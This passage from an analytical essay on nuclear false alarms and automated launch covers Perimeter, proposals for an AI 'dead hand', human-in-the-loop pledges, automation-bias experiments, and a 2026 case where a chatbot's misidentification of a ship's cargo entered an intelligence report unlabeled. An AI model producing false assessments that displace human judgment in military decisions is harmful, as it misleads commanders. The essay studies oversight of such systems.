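| November 1979 | Test data reached the live display | Officers overlook the silence of working sensors; an attack conference accepts the warning; the president orders a launch within minutes | 3 |
| September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight for missiles | Petrov endorses the alarm; higher headquarters accept it; radars wrongly confirm it; the leaders fire before any explosion | 4 |
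| January 1995, if the alert reached Yeltsin | The notice went astray, and the rocket looked like a possible Trident | Officers fail to see in time that the rocket is flying away from Russia; the leaders fire before any explosion | 2 |
| January 1995, if it did not | The same | As above, and higher headquarters accept the alarm | 3 |

By this count, Petrov's alarm, the most famous of the three, was the furthest from a launch. The Norwegian rocket came nearest, but only if Yeltsin's story is true. Barrett and colleagues also rank the 1995 rocket above Petrov's 1983 alarm. In their supplement, they treat Petrov's alarm as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference and the rocket as equal to a missile attack conference. They rank alarms by how high they rose, so their ranking depends even more on whether the briefcase came on.

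The count is rough, and people could reasonably divide the steps differently. In the Soviet case, the higher headquarters would have been studying the same satellite images as Petrov, so their agreement would not have been fully independent of his. If Blair is right that Moscow was prepared to launch on warning, the system was designed to allow firing before an explosion, and that step would have been a weaker barrier than it appears in the table.

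The number of safeguards that would have had to fail also doesn't give the probability of a launch. If three safeguards fail independently, all three will fail in one alarm in eight when each fails half the time, but in one in a million when each fails once in a hundred times. A crisis could weaken all three together by making officers readier to believe the display, commanders readier to accept their report, and leaders more afraid to wait. The same alarm might therefore have been much more likely to lead to a launch in October 1962 than on a quiet morning.

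### Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, and that nobody should count on this continuing. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since developed the argument. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and calls on security scholars to take luck seriously.

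In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and rejected the view that luck explains why none led to catastrophe. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

In each of the three alarms, officers checked or reported the warning as their jobs required, so disobedience explains little about these cases. At most, Petrov departed from his superiors' expectations by sounding more certain than he was. Lewis and colleagues concede that one could call his report negligent for that reason, but they count it among the cases in which prudent judgment prevented a disaster.

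Only some of the things that ended the alarms had been arranged beforehand. Engineers had given the American command posts separate lines to the sensors, and Soviet planners had put several headquarters and a practice of waiting between a satellite warning and a launch. But nobody had arranged for Petrov to be on duty in place of a sick colleague, for the Soviet Union not to be testing missiles during the NORAD alarm, or for all three alarms to come outside an acute crisis.

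Tertrais therefore has the better explanation of why these alarms did not lead to war. Most of what stopped them was there by design, and in each case several safeguards still remained. But the luck argument is stronger about the future, because all three alarms tested the safeguards under favourable conditions that nobody had chosen and that may not be present at the next alarm.

There is also some evidence that people were less composed than the official accounts suggest. Lewis and colleagues quote Charles Percy, a US senator who was at NORAD's headquarters during the 1979 alarm. He told a Senate hearing in 1982 that the six minutes "seemed like hours to us" and that "panic broke out". Harold Brown's memo to Carter, however, describes a prompt and orderly check. The officers may have panicked and still carried out the check correctly, but if so, it is less certain that they could do it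 again with more at stake.

The two readings also differ on what people learn from surviving an alarm. Lewis and colleagues worry that people come to remember near misses as non-events, which makes them overconfident. Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a student paper on the 1983 war scare, finds that experiencing nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. Both effects are plausible, since a frightened leader may become cautious, while an organisation that has dismissed a hundred alarms may conclude that its system works.

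### The risk of doubting a real attack

None of these alarms led to a nuclear war. If one had, there might be no historians or records left to document it. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, calls this a survivability bias and argues that it has characterised scholarship on the subject so far. Secrecy also distorts the record. Lewis and colleagues warn that the known cases may be only a fraction of the total, and that countries which publish more about their mistakes, such as the United States and Britain, can look more accident-prone than those which publish nothing. They found no reported case of near use in China, but this may be due more to secrecy than to safety.

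Judging warnings well means recognising both false alarms and real attacks. Every alarm in the record was false, so the record can provide evidence only of the first ability. An officer who dismissed every warning without assessing it would also have been right every time. Nobody knows how often officers like those at NORAD or Serpukhov-15 would wrongly dismiss a real attack, because no such attack has ever appeared on their screens.

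Officers might well get into the habit of dismissing alarms. On the figures assumed earlier, an officer who dismisses serious alarms in ordinary times will be right about 2,600 times for each time he is wrong, and he will probably never face a real attack. If he keeps up the habit during the crisis week and dismisses a report from one sensor, he will be wrong half the time. Harold Brown warned of a similar danger in 1980, when he said that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

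An enemy could also exploit the reasons people give for doubting an alarm. If officers are known to disbelieve small attacks, a small attack aimed at the leadership becomes more attractive. If they are used to stray data, an attacker might try to create some before striking. No event since 1980 has settled the question Hart and Goldwater raised about a real attack that began with such data.

Unlike a country that waits for explosions before retaliating, as the Soviet Union probably did in Petrov's time, a country that relies on launching before incoming missiles land cannot tolerate even a few wrong dismissals of real attacks. It therefore has a reason to train its officers to believe the warnings they see, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

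Exercises can measure some of this, but people who know they are in an exercise do not have to decide whether an attack is real. A proper test would have to put realistic attack data on live screens without warning anybody, which is more or less what happened by accident in November 1979.

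## Removing human choice to make a threat believable

A leader who is free to dismiss a false alarm is also free not to respond to a real attack. Once enemy warheads have landed, retaliation cannot save the people they killed and may bring a further attack on the survivors, so the leader might see no point in it. If an enemy expects her to think this way, her threat to retaliate is less likely to deter an attack.

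Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who makes a threat can gain by giving up the ability to back down. If a leader arranges beforehand for retaliation to happen even if she later opposes it, and the enemy knows this, the enemy has to expect retaliation. The enemy then probably won't attack, and she won't have to retaliate. It can therefore be rational for her to commit to retaliation even if retaliating after an attack would do her no good.

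### How certain a threat has to be

An enemy that expects to gain G from an attack and lose L if the other side retaliates should hold back when p × L is greater than G, where p is the probability it assigns to retaliation. Nuclear weapons make L enormous. If L is 100 times G, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter the attack, and raising the chance from 90% to 100% makes no difference.

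Removing human choice therefore helps most when the enemy thinks retaliation very unlikely. Few attackers would expect a president not to retaliate if American cities were destroyed, but threats to retaliate on behalf of allies are easier to doubt. The French president Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris", as the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop*. The formula also assumes that the enemy expects not to be attacked if it holds back. An enemy that believes it is about to be attacked may strike first, even if retaliation is certain.

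Schelling also described a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Unlike precommitment, it relies on the danger of an accident rather than the certainty of a response. In his example, which Schwartz and Horowitz retell, two mountain climbers are tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But if he moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to make him stop. A state can similarly raise the risk of war by putting its missiles on high alert or letting junior commanders fire them.

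### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took precommitment to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set off the device if they detected, say, five nuclear explosions, and nobody could stop it.

Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine is more frightening than any arsenal, and nobody's reluctance can stop it. But one fault, or one enemy who misunderstood the threat, would end humanity, and nobody could limit the damage. Kahn opposed building it and expected almost everyone to agree. Agreeing means accepting that a deterrent can be too dangerous to have even if it deters better than the alternatives.

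The machine also deters only if the enemy knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has switched on such a machine but plans to announce it the following Monday. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published a 1985 Soviet document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary".

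### How Perimeter worked

The name "Dead Hand" causes confusion because writers use it for two things. One is the fully automatic system that Belyakov wanted. The other is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union did build so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Combining the accounts of Podvig, of Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and of Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it would have worked roughly like this:

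1. In a crisis, the leaders issue the preliminary command. It authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If there have been explosions, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff.
4. If it cannot, the authority to launch passes to a small crew in a protected bunker.
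5. The crew's order launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.
6. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles, which fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, who interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, the first was a command rocket. A radio station near Moscow had ordered its launch, and the rocket relayed the order to a silo in Kazakhstan, whose missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

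Perimeter thus bypassed the missile crews, whose refusal could otherwise have prevented retaliation, and left the decision to a handful of people. A post on Daily Kos (2009), an American political blog, describes three or four officers in a concrete sphere deep underground near Moscow. In its account, they had the power to launch if three conditions on a checklist were met: the leaders had switched the system on, all communication with them had stopped, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers but puts them under the Urals.

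It is uncertain how free this crew was to refuse. Blair wrote that the crew was there only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Podvig says no outsider knows how much autonomy the reserve post had, but he concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

Perimeter required nuclear explosions, the loss of communications and a decision to switch it on, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. These conditions made it much less prone to false alarms than a system that fires on warning, but not immune to them. Barrett's paper for RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

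### Why the Soviet Union kept a crew

Soviet engineers designed a version that needed no human decision. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his subordinates had designed sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

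In an interview nine months earlier, also published by Hines and colleagues, Korobushin had instead said that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles, without anyone needing to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

Surikov's version is more likely to be right. It fits Belyakov's 1985 complaint that the proposal had received too little attention. Podvig also concludes from the Soviet documents that the leadership did not support the idea enough and that the command system never operated in this mode. Korobushin had a reason to leave out the crew, because he was telling an American that US plans to strike Soviet leaders would have been futile.

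There is little evidence of why Akhromeyev said no, and Surikov gave no reason. The Daily Kos blog post says the Soviets thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. This is plausible, but no document in Akhromeyev's own words supports it.

Perimeter's secrecy is harder to explain if its purpose was to frighten the United States. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain the basic principles of its command system to Washington. Two Soviet veterans, Valery Yarynich and a colleague, Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* in 2009 that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader who was sure that retaliation would follow even if he died had no need to fire on an ambiguous warning. Precommitment used this way protects against false alarms even if the enemy doesn't know about it.

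The United States relied more on people to make retaliation certain. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s senior commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. US land-based missiles have no automatic trigger, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, although the Air Force can launch them if the crews in their launch centres are incapacitated.

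### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They worried that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect might leave a president six minutes or less to respond. Under their proposal, the president would choose the responses in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, pick the approved response that fits and order it.

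Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. They objected that this would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike and would require a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
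- It could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they had equally little time and a reason to negotiate.

They conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a computer can learn the board game Go. They mainly wanted American planners to take shrinking decision times seriously, whichever option the planners chose.

The proposed system would launch on warning of an attack, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions. It would respond faster, but it would rely on the kind of data that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 and would lose Perimeter's best protection against error.

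O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed both the threat and the remedy. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary ICBM over long distances and so gives leaders more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also argued that an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. An automated commander could not be sure that its picture of the battlefield was accurate, whereas a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

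O'Brien's doubts about what computers can do are less convincing now than in 2019, but his point about data still holds, because even a more capable system cannot determine what has happened if all its data is forged or missing. He proposed cheaper ways to ensure retaliation, including mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed instructions for submarine captains to open if the government is destroyed.

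The United States has not adopted the proposal, but the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that the Pentagon's plans to modernise nuclear command include "essential building blocks" for a highly automated system.

### Testing automated threats on British voters and MPs

Whether automation makes a threat more believable depends partly on psychology. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain.

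In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on.

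| Study | Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed NATO action, against 10.9% |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | About 39% in both versions | Higher: support for NATO action about 9 points lower |

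In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the automated version that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They made the second study a harder test by removing this sentence and the matching one about Putin, because a real system might allow someone to override it. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

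The MPs each read both versions, in random order, which gave the small sample more statistical power. They did not think an automated threat was more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure how likely nuclear use was when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. Seeing the two threats together may also have made MPs look for a difference between them.

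In the first study, automation also added more than 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake. That perceived risk could discourage a government from automating, but it could also help the threat work, as moving nearer the cliff edge does in Schelling's example. MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) called the effects "meaningful but modest". Its main warning was that automation could support aggression. Perimeter was a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation, but in the paper's scenario, Russia uses automation to keep what it has seized. A state that was losing a conventional war, or whose leaders feared for their survival, might be tempted to do the same.

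The experiments probably overstate what a state could achieve by automating launch, because in their scenarios intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real. A real government would have trouble proving that its system existed, since it would not show an enemy the source code, and it would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that advances in AI have made such a system technically believable and that even a modest chance that it exists might make an opponent hesitate. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, the threat of sanctions against states that build such systems, and a treaty banning automated launch, though they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify.

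The trigger in their scenario would also be dangerous for Russia, because strike aircraft take off for many reasons, while five nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for something else. The more kinds of enemy action a state tries to deter automatically, the more innocent events can set off its response.

### When automation would lower the risk

Automation can prevent some attacks by making retaliation more certain, but it can also turn some false alarms into launches. It lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if

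fall in the yearly chance of attack > false alarms per year × added share of them that would end in a launch

The added share is the difference between how often the automated system would launch on a false alarm and how often people would.

There were 2.5 serious false alarms a year in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, if automation added a 0.1% chance of launch per alarm, or one launch for every 1,000 alarms, it would add 0.25 percentage points to the annual risk. If the chance of a real attack was 0.1% a year without automation, the total annual risk would rise from about 0.1% to 0.25% even if automation prevented every attack.

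If the system prevented every attack, it could add at most one mistaken launch per 2,500 alarms and still break even. At 2.5 alarms a year, that is one mistaken launch about every 1,000 years, so engineers would have to rely on simulations rather than experience. Simulations cannot include causes of error that nobody has thought of.

The result depends on the starting figures, none of which anybody has measured:

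| Situation | Chance of attack before automation | False alarms | Added share ending in launch | Fall in the chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 0.25 points, more than the whole risk |
| More dangerous year | 1% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 0.25 points, a quarter of the risk |
| Crisis week | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.005 points, a thousandth of the risk |
| Crisis week, less reliable system | 5% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5 points, a tenth of the risk |

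The crisis rows give the best case for automation and support the Soviet idea of switching it on only when war seems near. But they assume that a crisis does not produce more false alarms, even though both sides would be moving forces and firing test missiles or interceptors more often. They also assume that switching the system on would not frighten the enemy into attacking.

The calculation also counts a mistaken launch and a deliberate enemy attack as equally bad. It applies only to a system that acts on warnings, not to one that waits for explosions. The alarm rate comes from two unusually bad years in one country. At the American average for 1977 to 1983, about 0.9 serious alarms a year, the required fall in an ordinary year would be about 0.09 points, which is still nearly the whole risk. The calculation also covers only one country. If its rival automated too, each side's mistakes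 could set off the other's system.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that new weapons have raised the chance of attack well above 0.1%. If so, automation might be worth its risks, but only if it would prevent a large share of those attacks. The formula for deterrence is a reason to doubt that it would, since automation would make retaliation seem only a little more likely to an enemy who already thinks it fairly likely.

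### Whether doubting an alarm weakens a threat

The argument for precommitment is against letting people refuse to retaliate after a real attack, not against letting them reject a false alarm. If the United States had launched missiles in November 1979, when test data was mistaken for signs of a Soviet attack, its threats before the launch would have been no more believable.

The Perimeter checklist seems meant to prevent officers from refusing to retaliate while still letting them express doubt about the facts. All three questions were factual, and none was about whether retaliation would do any good. But an officer who did not want to kill millions of people could have said he was not sure the lines were dead, so a government that wants to rule out refusal completely has to rule out doubt as well.

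Officers' doubt about warnings weakens a threat when it leads them to dismiss real attacks, but mainly if their state cannot retaliate unless it launches before the attack lands. If officers would dismiss one real attack in ten, an attacker has a 10% chance of destroying the silo missiles on the ground. The attacker still faces retaliation if enough other weapons survive.

When a state uses nuclear risk to force concessions, it makes a threat that leaves something to chance, which works because things might go wrong. Officers who reliably catch errors make that threat less frightening, just as a safety rope would weaken the climber's threat. People who can recognise a false alarm are therefore an obstacle for a government like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, but almost entirely an advantage for a government that only wants to prevent an attack on itself.

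### Forces that can wait

The main alternative to automation is weapons that will survive an attack. Submarines at sea are the usual example, because an enemy cannot find them to target them. A leader with such forces can wait for explosions, find out who was responsible and then decide. According to Podvig, Soviet planners reasoned this way.

This does not fully answer Schelling, because survivable weapons guarantee that a state can retaliate but not that it will want to. A president with submarines may find revenge as pointless as one without them. But the enemy cannot know whether the president would retaliate, and by the formula even a small chance of devastating retaliation is usually enough to deter an attack. A state with survivable forces also avoids the harm of acting on false alarms.

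However, they reduce haste only if a country's own leaders trust them. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet leaders who really understood their forces did not believe those forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so the basic Soviet posture was to strike first. Korobushin denied any such intention, but described to Hines and colleagues a command system built for speed. Radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and a decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. He thought this left enough time to launch even if the leaders deliberated for more than ten minutes. Both men contradict parts of Podvig's account and each other, but their testimony suggests at least that not everyone in Moscow was confident in delayed retaliation.

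The same disagreement underlies the debate over taking land-based missiles off high alert. NTI's *Building Global Security by Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* argues that keeping missiles ready to launch immediately raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. An article published by IEER, an American research institute, adds that lower readiness on both sides would reduce the need for large arsenals, which countries keep partly because they fear losing many weapons in a surprise attack. In 1993 Blair wanted both countries to go further and store warheads separately from their missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), insiders have often criticised launch on warning, but successive administrations have kept the option to launch promptly.

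Defenders of prompt launch, such as the Heritage Foundation, reply that an enemy has less reason to attack silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive. Silo missiles are also a hedge in case someone finds a way to track submarines. Taking missiles off alert has its own danger. A country that began putting them back on alert in a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack, which would give its rival a reason to strike before the missiles were ready.

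These are good reasons to keep the ability to launch quickly, but weaker reasons to rely on it. An attacker cannot count on finding the missiles in their silos as long as the president might launch them, even if the president privately intends to wait. The United States can therefore get much of the deterrent benefit of prompt launch without promising to fire on a warning. An automatic system that fired on warning would remove the attacker's doubt about whether the missiles would be launched, but the president could no longer choose to wait.

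## When a human in the loop decides little

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. If they keep that commitment, AI is more likely to influence a launch by sorting and summarising sensor data for the person who decides than by ordering the launch itself. That person may have full authority and still add little to the decision, because everything they know about the attack has come through the AI.

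### In the loop and on the loop

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, uses a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon can engage a target only after an operator has selected that target and authorised the attack. A human on the loop can stop an automated action, but the action doesn't need human approval. Full automation involves no human.

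If a duty officer is confused or unconvinced and does nothing, a system with a human in the loop will not fire, because it needs her approval, but a system with a human on the loop will, because she only supervises it. She is quite likely to do nothing when she has three minutes to decide.

The definition requires a person to act, even if she has nothing to decide. The crew of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, was in the loop because the command rockets could not launch without the crew's order. But if Bruce Blair was right that the crew only carried out mechanical procedures, it decided almost nothing.

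### What governments have promised

Many of the pledges are recent, and several governments repeated theirs for the 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information used to make it. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's collection, which has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

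| State | Main commitment | Covers the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 NPT report: a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Britain | 2022 paper with the United States and France: human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| France | 2026 NPT report, which refers back to the 2022 paper | Yes |
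| Russia | 2026 NPT report: human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Not explicitly |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| India | 2026 statement: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international document with wording close to the 2022 paper's | Yes |

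The US Congress's defence act for 2025 requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The requirement doesn't cover anything that happens before the president decides.

Even the broader wording is vague. The human "in the loop" for informing the president could be someone who reads raw radar returns or someone who clicks to forward a summary written by a language model. The nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and according to the Arms Control Association the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The complaint is fair, but it also suits a government that doesn't want others to examine its systems.

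Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, asked a Pugwash meeting of scientists what "in the loop" would mean if the president were "informed only by screens driven by GPT" (*AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin, 2025). He noted that the promise to keep a human in the loop is clearly meant to cover the launch decision, but asked whether it also covers the assessment of early warning.

### What a person needs in order to say no

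The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 suggest that a human in the loop is a real check only if that person has independent evidence, time, the competence to judge, the authority to say no, and confidence that saying no will not be punished.

Suppose a warning centre installs an AI system that processes all the satellite and radar data, discards whatever it classes as harmless and shows the duty officer the result on one screen. One night the screen shows forty missiles and a confidence level of 97%.

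She has no independent evidence. In November 1979, officers could compare NORAD's display with data that came directly from the sensors. If the AI system has replaced those direct lines, a second screen will only repeat the first. The 97% doesn't help either, because it was calculated by the same system that may be wrong. Petrov doubted his computer, but he could also look at the satellite picture. Shanahan warns that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. He wants governments to examine both the nuclear command system and the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that feed into nuclear decisions.

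Giving the operator the raw data would restore the evidence she needs to judge the alarm, but she might not have time to use it. The warning centre bought the automated system because there was too much data for people to read. She needs a small set of readings chosen in advance, such as whether the radar that should detect the missiles is working and whether it has detected anything.

Duty officers become competent partly through practice. In 1979 American officers held 78 conferences on possible threats to North America. If an AI system had settled 95% of those cases, the officers would have held about four conferences, on the hardest cases, and would have had far less chance to learn what a false alarm looks like.

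Her authority may also be weaker than it looks. If the system sends its assessment to higher headquarters and to her at the same time, she can disagree but cannot hold the alarm back. The Soviet computer apparently worked this way in 1983. And if her superiors record every time she overrules the machine, she may be more afraid of having to explain herself than of repeating its mistake. Similar fears reportedly led Russian radar operators in 1995 to pass the question to their superiors. An officer with an AI system could simply agree with its assessment instead.

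### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It can make a person act on a false alert or miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be among professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

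| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time. They could see the image themselves, so they met the condition of independent evidence, which evidently isn't enough by itself. The experiment did not use a real AI product, and reading a mammogram differs in many ways from assessing a missile warning.

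*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military study, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds, each lasting seven or ten seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and its source was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

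In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn when to question it as they gain more knowledge.

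These figures measure how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't directly measure bias. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had also been to university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper reports 14% against 23% in its summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its text, but the ratio is similar. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human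 made little difference. The civilians barely responded to either the adviser's testing or whether it was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets needed less advice because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The result is an encouraging sign for training, but the cadets were students with nothing at stake, and no one has published a comparable test of officers who watch for missiles.

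People can also trust machines too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Telling officers to be suspicious of AI would therefore replace some errors with others. They need to know when to trust it, which is hard to learn from a system that is nearly always right. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

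### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had helped to write the report. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

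*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when it went out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air.

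Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin. According to the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they "dug deeper into the report" and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Nobody has reported what made them look. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion about how China would have responded to a boarding.

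The officials had time to re-examine the underlying intelligence and the authority to call the operation off. This was not a missile warning, and no nuclear forces are known to have been involved. A president with a few minutes to answer an apparent missile attack could not have traced a claim to its source in the same way.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right about the analyst but probably not about the commanders, who trusted what looked like ordinary intelligence, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had produced it. Training them to question AI would not have helped unless someone had labelled the report as AI-generated. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before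 and that the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

If warning officers give intelligence as much weight as a sensor, as Blair says NORAD did, a chatbot's false report that an enemy is preparing to attack and an error by one sensor could still together give them high confidence in an attack.

### Where AI is entering missile warning

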